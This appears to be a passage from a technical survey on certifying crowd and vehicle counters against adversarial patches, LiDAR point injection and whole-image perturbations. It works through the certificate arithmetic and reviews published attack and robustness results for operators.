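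A system could protect a count in the same way by taking the median of the counts from the small clouds. If an attacker adds 20 points, at most 20 of the 400 counts change, so the median can move by at most 20 places in their sorted order. But a distant pedestrian may reflect only 50 laser pulses, so most of the 400 clouds would contain none of that person's points. Using far fewer, larger clouds would keep people recognisable but tolerate far fewer altered points.

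Rotating a point cloud is simpler than rotating an image because point clouds have no pixel grid, so rotation introduces no interpolation error. The verifier in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) covers rotation, shearing, twisting and tapering for networks that classify an object or label its parts. However, rotating the points of a scanned car does not give the same points as scanning the rotated car, because the laser would strike different surfaces.

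The robustness of detectors that locate objects in point clouds has mostly been tested rather than proved. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) attacked several detectors on two large road-scene datasets. Those that group points into vertical columns, called pillars, withstood shifted points well but were susceptible to injected ones, which the paper attributes to the coarseness of the columns. A counter built on such a detector would therefore be more likely to count extra vehicles than to miss real ones under these attacks. Denser point clouds did not make the detectors more robust.

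### A turning car seen by two sensors

*COMMIT* certifies detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR. It covers physical changes to one vehicle, the car in front, which may turn by up to 30° either way or be anywhere from 10 to 15 metres ahead. The CARLA driving simulator produces the matching image and point cloud for each position.

The method follows the approach to rotation in *TSS*, with separate noise for each sensor. It simulates the car at steps of 0.1° and runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies at each step. Let M_x be the largest L2 distance between the picture at any angle and at the nearest tested step, M_p the same distance for the point cloud, and σ_x and σ_p the two noise levels. The median confidence at any angle is then at least the lowest value, over all tested steps, of the percentile

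Φ(−√(M_x²/σ_x² + M_p²/σ_p²)).

With M_x = 0.15, M_p = 0.20 and both noise levels at 0.25, the square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, which gives the 16th percentile. If the 16th percentile of the confidence is at least 0.8 at every step, the detector is certain to report the car with a confidence of at least 0.8. Bounding each coordinate of the box above and below in the same way limits where the box can be, and so how low its IoU with the true box can fall.

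The proof assumes that, between two neighbouring steps, the image and point cloud differ from those at the steps by no more than those at the two steps differ from each other. *COMMIT* supports this assumption with measurements, whereas *TSS* proves its bound on the changes between steps.

The table gives the share of 62 simulated scenes with a certificate, for a confidence of at least 0.8 and for an IoU above 0.5.

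| Detector and sensors | Turn ±30°: confidence | Turn ±30°: IoU | 10–15 m: confidence | 10–15 m: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon, camera | 75.81% | 0% | 27.42% | 0% |
| SECOND, LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs, both | 50.00% | 53.23% | 61.29% | 48.39% |
| FocalsConv, both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's headline figures for rotation, 100% for confidence and 53.23% for IoU, come from two different detectors. FocalsConv is certified to detect a rotated car but not to place its bounding box accurately. Only CLOCs has both kinds of certificate, and for rotations of up to 30°, at most half of the scenes can have both. Using two sensors did not guarantee robustness, since FocalsConv lost every certificate once the distance could vary by 5 metres.

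Certified IoU is more useful for counting in 3D than in images. Cars that overlap in a photograph still occupy different spaces, so their true 3D boxes hardly ever overlap. Certifying an IoU above one half for each of ten cars would therefore guarantee ten separate boxes. *COMMIT* certifies only the front car and doesn't limit the number of extra boxes. It describes an extension to several objects as straightforward, but this would require matching boxes across noisy copies, which greatly reduced precision in *Detection as Regression*.

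Counting needs no such extension, because the theorem holds for any number the system outputs. If the total number of boxes replaces the confidence, the lower percentiles give a lower limit on the median count and the matching upper percentiles give an upper limit. For example, if the lowest 16th percentile over all steps is 9 vehicles and the highest 84th percentile is 12, the median count, including false boxes, stays between 9 and 12 while the car turns. Computing these limits requires simulating the scene at every step, so the method suits testing before installation better than live footage.

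### A patch under changed light

An attacker's patch may hang in a square from noon until dusk. The changing light also alters every pixel outside the patch, so a certificate computed from a test image taken at noon does not cover the same patch at dusk.

The problem largely disappears on live footage, because the operator can compute a capped-cell interval directly from the dusk picture. It remains if the camera adjusts its exposure in response to the patch, which spreads the patch's effect over the whole frame.

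A certificate issued in advance has to cover every light level. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, a uniform brightness change of up to 40% has only 205 possible values, from −102 to 102. The operator can compute a patch interval at each level and keep the lowest L and the highest U. This takes 205 runs for a capped density map and 24,805 for ObjectSeeker, which needs 121 per picture. This method also handles saturated pixels correctly, since each brightness-adjusted copy of the picture can include them. A uniform change does not cover the shadows and street lamps of real dusk.

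Blur enlarges the area a patch can affect. If the lens mixes each pixel with neighbours up to 6 pixels away, a patch 81 pixels wide can affect a square 93 pixels wide. In the earlier network with 33-pixel receptive fields, the patch then reaches 16 cells along each axis instead of 15, and the largest possible increase in the count rises from 112.5 people to 128. Rotating the camera can have a larger effect, because an 81-pixel square rotated by 45° needs an upright square 115 pixels wide to contain it, and the certificate has to cover a patch of that size.

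Certificates for light and movement, in turn, don't cover printed patterns, which are neither brightness changes nor rotations. Li and colleagues do certify some mixtures that include arbitrary pixel changes. In their rotation proof, any gap left between M and R leaves room for extra noise. For rotations of up to 30° with brightness changes of up to 20%, they certified 26.8% of ImageNet pictures, and 26.6% when the attacker could also add noise with an L2 norm of 0.05. But that norm allows a change of only about 7 brightness steps in each of the three colour values of a single pixel. They intend the noise allowance to cover an attacker who performs the rotation imprecisely.

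The same limit applies to *COMMIT*. A printed patch on a car barely changes the car's shape in the point cloud, but it adds its full norm to the distance between the original and patched camera images. For a 20-pixel patch, that norm can be 138 times the camera noise of 0.25, which drops the percentile in the bound to nearly zero.

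## Which assumptions fail when an attacker knows part of the pipeline

A patch certificate already allows for an attacker who knows the whole model. In the capped density map described earlier, a patch 81 pixels wide can add at most 112.5 people to the count, because it reaches at most 225 cells and no cell can exceed 0.5. Both limits hold whatever the attacker knows, including the network's weights.

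An attacker who knows part of the pipeline from scene to count, such as the camera's position, the resizing step or the network family, can more easily find changes that the threat set leaves out. For instance, someone who knows where the camera hangs can judge how near a print must be to look bigger than the certificate covers. The operator can usually fix this by enlarging the threat set, which widens the certified count interval.

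The calculations in this section continue the earlier example of a 1,024 × 768 pixel image, with receptive fields that are 33 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, and a cap of 0.5 people per cell. Their results illustrate the arithmetic and are not measured performance.

### How large a print appears

Certificates state a patch's size in pixels, but an attacker chooses it in metres. For a flat print that faces the camera,

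p = f·w / Z,

where w is the width of the print, Z its distance from the camera and f the focal length in pixels. The table applies this to a print 0.4 metres wide and a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

| Distance (m) | Width in the picture (pixels) | Cells reached | Most people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 49 | 24.5 |
| 5 | 80 | 196 | 98 |
| 2.5 | 160 | 576 | 288 |

Carrying the same sheet of paper from 20 metres to 2.5 multiplies the possible increase in the count by almost twelve.

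A certificate therefore has to specify the largest allowed ratio of width to distance. With this lens, 80 pixels corresponds to a ratio of 8%, which covers the 0.4-metre print at 5 metres or more and a 2-metre banner at 25 metres or more. A barrier 5 metres from the camera is enough for the 0.4-metre print, but a 2-metre banner at 10 metres would still be 200 pixels wide. For a zoom camera, the calculation must use the longest focal length.

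Tests on digital images show that the damage grows steeply with patch size. In *Harnessing Perceptual Adversarial Patches for Crowd Counting*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) optimised patches on one crowd counter and tested them on others, using part A of the ShanghaiTech dataset. A patch made on CSRNet raised that counter's mean absolute error from 67.0 to 568.4 at 81 pixels and to 2,234.4 at 163 pixels. On DM-Count, which was not used to make the patch, the error rose from 58.2 to 249.1 at the smaller size and 626.9 at the larger.

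Shape mattered much less. Circles and trapezoids of about the same area did roughly as much damage as squares. But a circle with the same area as a square 81 pixels wide is 91.4 pixels across, so a certificate for the square does not cover it. Certifying a square 92 pixels wide instead raises the bound from 112.5 people to 128.

Distance also weakens an attack by blurring its fine detail. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested patches on the edges of real traffic signs. The success rate fell with distance, even though the patch and sign shrink together in the image, while the viewing angle made little difference. A proof should not rely on distance weakening the attack, because a coarser pattern may keep working from farther away.

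### When processing spreads a patch

The threat set assumes that every pixel outside the patch keeps its clean value. However, a camera and some software have usually processed the picture before it reaches the network.

Many compression formats work on blocks 16 pixels wide, so a patch p pixels wide touches at most ⌈(p − 1)/16⌉ + 1 blocks along each axis. A patch 20 pixels wide can touch three. The decoder may return different values anywhere in those blocks, so the patch can alter a square 48 pixels wide. That square reaches 100 cells, which raises the bound on added people from 24.5 to 50.

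The effects of video compression are harder to contain. Encoders predict blocks from their neighbours and from earlier frames, so a patch can affect pixels outside its own area and in later frames. Many encoders also share a fixed number of bits across the frame, so an intricate patch can lower the picture quality elsewhere. Enlarging the assumed patch by a fixed margin does not account for these effects. The cleanest fix is to count inside the camera, before compression, but the camera must have hardware that can run the network.

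Resizing spreads a patch by a small, predictable amount. If software doubles a picture's width and height by blending neighbouring pixels, a 20-pixel-wide patch becomes up to 42 pixels wide, not 40. The bound stays valid if the operator uses the patch's width after resizing.

Automatic exposure breaks the locality assumption because a bright patch can make the camera darken the whole frame. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested how such changes affect counting without an attacker, applying 23 kinds of synthetic degradation at three strengths to 2,432 crowd images and running 26 counters on them. Sensor and exposure faults raised the counting error by 63.3% on average, and encoding and transport faults raised it by 32.1%. Highlight clipping, in which bright areas turn uniformly white, raised it by 86.2%. The strengths were not calibrated to what a patch could cause, so these figures measure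 the counters' sensitivity to degradation, not the effect of an attack.

An operator can lock the exposure, but the pictures will be poor when the light changes. If the exposure isn't locked, the threat set has to combine every patch with every exposure the camera might choose. Checking each brightness level separately took 205 runs in the earlier example, and it cannot restore detail that clipping has destroyed.

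A camera could also limit the effect by setting its exposure from the median brightness of 48 tiles. A patch that touches four tiles could then move the median by at most four places in the sorted brightness values, which leaves a short range of exposures to check.

The network may contain steps that use the whole image. Transformers let distant regions influence one another, and some networks rescale their values by an average over the entire image. Some programs choose the rounding scale for each image from its largest internal value, which a patch can change. Any of these steps invalidates the limit on how many cells a patch can affect, even if each filter is small. Splitting the image into tiles avoids the problem if the program processes each tile entirely on its own.

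### More than one patch

For the capped map, the bounds for separate patches add up. Masking handles multiple patches less well. Double masking against two patches has to consider up to four masks at once, which takes about 100 times as many copies of the image as one patch does. ObjectSeeker's estimated recall fell to 5.1% when two patches lay over the object.

Dividing one patch into pieces can change the count more than adding a second patch. A square 81 pixels wide has the same area as 81 squares that are each 9 pixels wide, but each small square reaches up to 36 cells. If the small squares are far apart, together they reach 2,916 cells and could add 1,458 people to the count. A certificate that limits only the total altered area would have to allow for this far larger figure.

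Stating the limit in cells instead of patches lets one guarantee cover patches of different numbers and sizes. If all the altered regions together reach at most m cells, the count can fall by at most the sum of the m fullest cells and rise by at most m·v minus the sum of the m emptiest, where v is the per-cell cap. With m = 225, the certificate covers an 81-pixel square, four 20-pixel squares or six 9-pixel squares. The interval is usually wider than the one for a single square because the fullest cells may come from anywhere in the picture.

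Most physical evidence on how the number of adversarial objects affects an attack comes from imaging other than photography. *SAIPAS* (2025) attacked programs that recognise targets in radar images, using corner reflectors, metal objects that return a strong echo. Three reflectors around a target fooled the programs 40.7% of the time, four 69.1% and eight 82.2%. With eight, at least two were visible from every direction. More reflectors take more effort to place and are easier to notice, according to the paper. An operator might use such limits to choose a plausible number of patches to certify against, but the certificate would not cover an attack that used more.

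### Changes that are not patches

A patch certificate doesn't require the patch to be printed. Light projected onto a bounded area belongs to the ordinary patch threat set if nothing outside that area changes. Stray light and reflections break this condition, and the camera's exposure control can too.

Something stuck to the lens is badly out of focus, so it appears as a faint tint or blur over much of the frame. The patch model would have to allow arbitrary changes to all of those pixels, which leaves no useful bound. A few numbers, such as position, width and opacity, can describe the blemish, and a certificate could cover ranges of these numbers, as parameter-space radii do for brightness or blur. Nobody appears to have certified a count against such a blemish. Among the degradations that Hasan and Peng tested, blurring the distant part of the scene raised the error most, by 98.8%, and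 lens flare raised it by 66.3%.

Interference with a sensor may corrupt whole rows of pixels. A single row across the example picture reaches 5 × 128 = 640 cells and could add 320 people to the count. That is almost three times as many as the 81-pixel square could add, although the row has only a sixth as many pixels. Counting in separate horizontal bands would suit this threat better than counting in square tiles, because a row lies in only one band.

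An attacker who can alter the video stream can change the whole picture instead of just one region. Anisha, Wang and Chellappan (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations with Cross-paradigm Transferability on Localized Crowd Counting*, trained a network to add a faint pattern across the picture that makes crowd counters miss people. A pattern made for the counter HMoDE raised the error of a different counter, P2PNet, from 46.12 to 420.71 on part A of ShanghaiTech. The test pictures average about 433 people, so P2PNet must have missed most of the people.

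A patch is much worse at lowering a count than at raising it. When Liu and colleagues used their 81-pixel patch to lower the count, an attacker with full access to CSRNet raised its error only from 67.0 to 72.9. This is probably in part because a density map has no natural maximum but cannot usefully go below zero, so a patch can add far more people than it can remove. A change to the whole image, by contrast, can weaken the evidence for everyone at once.

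Anisha and colleagues state a limit of 8 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel value, but the picture quality they report does not fit this limit. A change of at most 8 steps gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 decibels. They report about 19, which corresponds to a typical change of 28 steps. Most of the other attacks in their comparison, with the same stated limit, also score well below 30, so the measure may include another difference, such as resizing. They report only digital results and leave physical attacks to future work.

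Of the certificates described earlier, interval propagation comes closest to covering this attack. The Bound Tightening Network's certificates for MCNN allow changes of up to 5 steps. A system could also cover a patch by allowing the cells that the patch reaches to take any value up to the cap and using interval bounds for the rest. The count could then change by at most the patch allowance plus the noise allowance. For many sites, authenticating the video stream and locking the camera housing would be cheaper, but these measures only reduce the risk and don't guarantee a bound on the count.

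### Steps after the certified output

Operators usually compare a count with a limit, average it, or add it to a running total before acting on it, and each of these steps needs its own guarantee.

Suppose a square has a safety limit of 180 people, and the system reports 176 with a certified interval of [150, 190]. An attacker who knows the limit needs to move the count by only four, and the certificate does not rule this out. If the operator instead closes the gates whenever the upper end of the interval reaches 180, no patch in the threat set can hide overcrowding that the counter would otherwise have reported. The drawback is that the gates will often close early, here at a reported count of about 166.

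Averaging counts over time gives less protection than it seems to. The average count lies between the averages of the lower and upper limits. If every frame has the interval [138, 171], the average over a minute has the same interval, because a patch on a wall shifts the count in the same direction in every frame and the errors don't cancel.

Running totals are worse because their uncertainty grows over time. Suppose a gate counter reports 10 entries a minute with an interval of [8, 12]. After an hour it reports 600 entries, with a certified range of 480 to 720. If the exits have the same counts and intervals, the reported number of people inside has not changed, but the guarantee allows an error of 240 in either direction. Periodically counting everyone inside from a wide view would stop this growth.

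Duplicate removal can undo a certificate if it comes after the certified stage. ObjectSeeker's proof covers its own pruning step, but if an operator then runs the output through a standard duplicate filter, a false box with a high score can cause the filter to delete the box that the proof guaranteed. The proof has to cover every step that can remove a box.

Trackers, which link detections of the same person across frames, can mask an attack's effect on the count or make it worse. In *UV-Attack* (2025), a printed pattern had success rates of 84% in a hallway, 83% on a lawn and 80% in a library against the person detector Faster R-CNN. Each test used about a minute of video at 30 frames a second. Suppose the pattern hid its wearer in 84% of frames, independently each time. A tracker that needs five detections in a row would almost never start a track. A tracker that keeps a track for 30 frames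 without a detection would have only a 0.5% chance of losing it in any given stretch of 30. Real misses cluster, so these figures are not forecasts, but the same weakness in the detector could produce very different counts depending on the tracker.

A certificate for a tracker has to cover every frame that still affects the tracker's memory. At 25 frames a second, a ten-second memory means 250 frames, each of which may contain the patch in a different place. A more lenient tracker also keeps false people in memory for longer, which shifts the risk from missing people to counting extra ones.

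### From the proof to the running program

A proof covers the program the researchers analysed, which may differ from the one that runs. Small computers near cameras often store a network's numbers as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers to save time and energy. Hasan and Peng tested both versions of each counter on four image datasets. The 8-bit version lost less accuracy on degraded images in 60 of the 104 comparisons and more in 44. On part B of ShanghaiTech, switching to 8-bit integers raised MCNN's average error on degraded images from 41.9 to 52.4. Using 16-bit floating-point numbers barely changed the results.

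Whether a certificate remains valid after this conversion depends on its proof. The capped-cell bound still holds if the cap remains in place and the rounding scale is fixed in advance, because rounding does not change which pixels affect a cell. Interval bounds depend on the exact weights, and masking certificates depend on the network's outputs on particular images, so the operator has to compute both again for the 8-bit network.

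Even tiny rounding errors can invalidate a proof. Double masking assumes that the model always gives the same answer for the same pixels, but some GPUs add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding and may swap two nearly tied scores. Running the GPU in deterministic mode fixes this but is usually slower. Interval methods should round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

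A robustness proof based on random sampling assumes that the attacker doesn't know which samples will be drawn. Suppose a system takes the median count over 100 copies of a picture, each of which keeps 45 randomly chosen pixels out of 717,000. An attacker who changes 51 pixels without knowing the choices affects about 0.3% of the copies on average. If a predictable random seed lets the attacker work out the choices, changing 51 pixels can affect 51 copies, which is enough to control the median. Drawing fresh, unpredictable random numbers after the camera has taken the picture prevents this and adds almost no overhead.

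The small chance that a sampled certificate is wrong also adds up over many frames. At 99.9% confidence, a system that certifies one frame a minute may issue 1.4 false certificates a day. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% reduces this to about one every two years. When all 100,000 noisy copies agree and σ = 0.5, the change lowers the largest possible radius only from 1.91 to 1.82, so there is little reason to keep the lower confidence.

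Publishing certificates does not help an attacker inside the threat set, where no attack can succeed. But it can reveal where the proof stops, especially if an operator releases the radius for each picture or a map of the locations where the proof fails. These gaps may be real weaknesses, as Zhou and colleagues found when they attacked uncertified pictures. An operator could publish the threat set and the overall results and keep the maps private, but outsiders could not then check individual certificates.

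### How far limited knowledge goes against crowd counters

Wu and colleagues distinguish attackers with full knowledge, who can use the target's parameters, from attackers with limited knowledge, who only have access to other crowd counters. For the limited case, they optimised one patch jointly against CSRNet, CAN and DA-Net, then tested it on MCNN and CMTL. The table gives the mean absolute error with their largest patch, which is 163 pixels wide.

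| Target | No patch | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCNN | 110.20 | 164.05 | 432.05 |
| CMTL | 101.30 | 170.02 | 402.51 |

A patch made without access to the target added about a sixth as much error to MCNN as one made with access, and less than a quarter as much to CMTL. CAN was one of the three counters used to make the limited-knowledge patch, so its similar results with limited knowledge (405.03) and full knowledge (410.23) don't measure how well an attack works without access to the target.

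Wu and colleagues also printed a patch and photographed it in a shopping mall. Estimates with the patch differed from those without it by 982.9% for CAN, 526.2% for CSRNet, 252.2% for DA-Net, 100% for MCNN and 76.9% for CMTL. The patch was meant to raise every count tenfold, but the estimates from MCNN and CMTL fell almost to zero. An attacker with this patch could have disrupted the count but not controlled whether it rose or fell. The test used one mall, the results include no ordinary poster of the same size for comparison, and Wu and colleagues call their physical evaluation "somewhat weak".

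In the later tests by Liu and colleagues, a rough idea of the network's design was often enough for an effective attack. Their method encourages a patch to exploit features that many counters share. An 81-pixel patch made on DM-Count raised the error of BL, which also processes the picture in a single column of layers, from 61.8 to 747.5. Patches made on other counters had almost no effect on SASNet, which has several branches, and raised its error from 52.8 to at most 56.5. Patches made on MCNN, also branched, did little to other designs. Choosing a branched network doesn't protect an operator if the attacker obtains a similar one. With full access, the same method raised SASNet's error to 200.0.

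SASNet's reported error with 40-pixel patches made on other counters is between 107 and 110, about twice its error with patches four times as large in area. Liu and colleagues do not explain this anomaly, so the small-patch results are weak evidence about how attacks transfer between counters.

When the attacker didn't know the training images, the patch caused slightly less error in CAN and much less in DM-Count. With the CSRNet used to make the patch trained on street scenes and the target models trained on denser crowds, CAN's error was 200.9, compared with 212.5 when both CSRNet and the target were trained on the dense crowds. DM-Count's error was 155.8, compared with 249.1.

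The new attack also defeated counters retrained with randomised ablation, the defence that Wu and colleagues had proposed. With full access, it raised the error to 621.3 for the retrained CSRNet and 699.6 for the retrained CAN, both higher than the errors for the original networks. Retraining lowered DM-Count's error under the attack from 751.3 to 386.5. The earlier reductions in error therefore did not carry over reliably to the new attack.

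For a physical test, Liu and colleagues printed a patch made on CSRNet and took 110 photographs in schools, cafes, subway stations and elsewhere. The prints were 5 to 40 centimetres wide and 1 to 5 metres from the camera. DM-Count's mean absolute error in these photographs was 135.4. Without the error for the same scenes with no patch, it is hard to tell how much of this the patch caused. The average also combines prints of very different apparent sizes, which would range from 10 to 400 pixels wide with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

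Newer counters may resist these patches better. When Anisha and colleagues attacked FIDTM with the patch method from Liu's team, the error rose only from 28.1 to 32.7. Their own whole-image pattern, made on SASNet, raised it to 259.8 in that comparison and to 338.7 in another table, and they do not explain the difference. The patterns also transferred between counters that output density maps and those that output points. In the weakest case they reported on part A, the error rose from 74.80 to 171.53.

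Image classifiers show a similar gap between full and limited knowledge. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested attacks that change a small share of scattered pixels. Conventional versions almost always fooled the network they were made on, but fooled five unseen networks at most 20.3% of the time on average. The best new version reached 42.1%. Attacks are getting better at fooling unseen networks, so a defence that relies on keeping the model secret is likely to weaken over time, while a certificate that assumes the attacker has full knowledge will not.

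### Whether a printer can produce the worst case

Patch certificates cover an attacker who can set every pixel in the patch to any value. But a printer can produce only a limited range of colours, and the air, lens and sensor all blur the printed pattern. The proofs therefore arguably cover patterns that no one can put in front of a camera, and the intervals on the count are wider than necessary.

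Some experiments support this. *STROKE* (2026) describes an attack that fooled image classifiers 99% of the time on digital pictures, but only 46% when a camera photographed them from 20 centimetres away with no tilt. A rival attack was less successful on the digital pictures, at 85%, but more successful on the photographed ones, at 52%. These were preliminary tests under easy conditions, and a street camera would probably lose more detail.

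Other attacks lose less of their effectiveness in the physical world. The 80% to 84% success rates in *UV-Attack* came from ordinary video of a person in three different places, though the attackers had optimised the pattern on the same detector. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports high success rates for patches printed and placed in real scenes. Physical limits make many attacks less reliable, but they don't provide a number that a proof could use.

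Narrowing the threat set to the colours an attacker can print would tighten only some certificates. Bounds based on masks, tiles or capped cells don't depend on what a patch shows, so they would stay the same. Interval propagation could give tighter bounds, because if a printer can produce only values between 0.1 and 0.9, the starting intervals inside the patch become 20% narrower. But this gain depends on the lighting and on the attacker using paper. A phone or an advertising screen can produce brighter colours than a print, and an attacker who knew about the restriction would have a reason to use one.

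For object counting, assumptions about a patch's size matter far more than assumptions about its printed pattern. Moving the 0.4-metre patch from 5 metres to 2.5 metres from the camera almost triples the bound for the capped counter, whatever the pattern.
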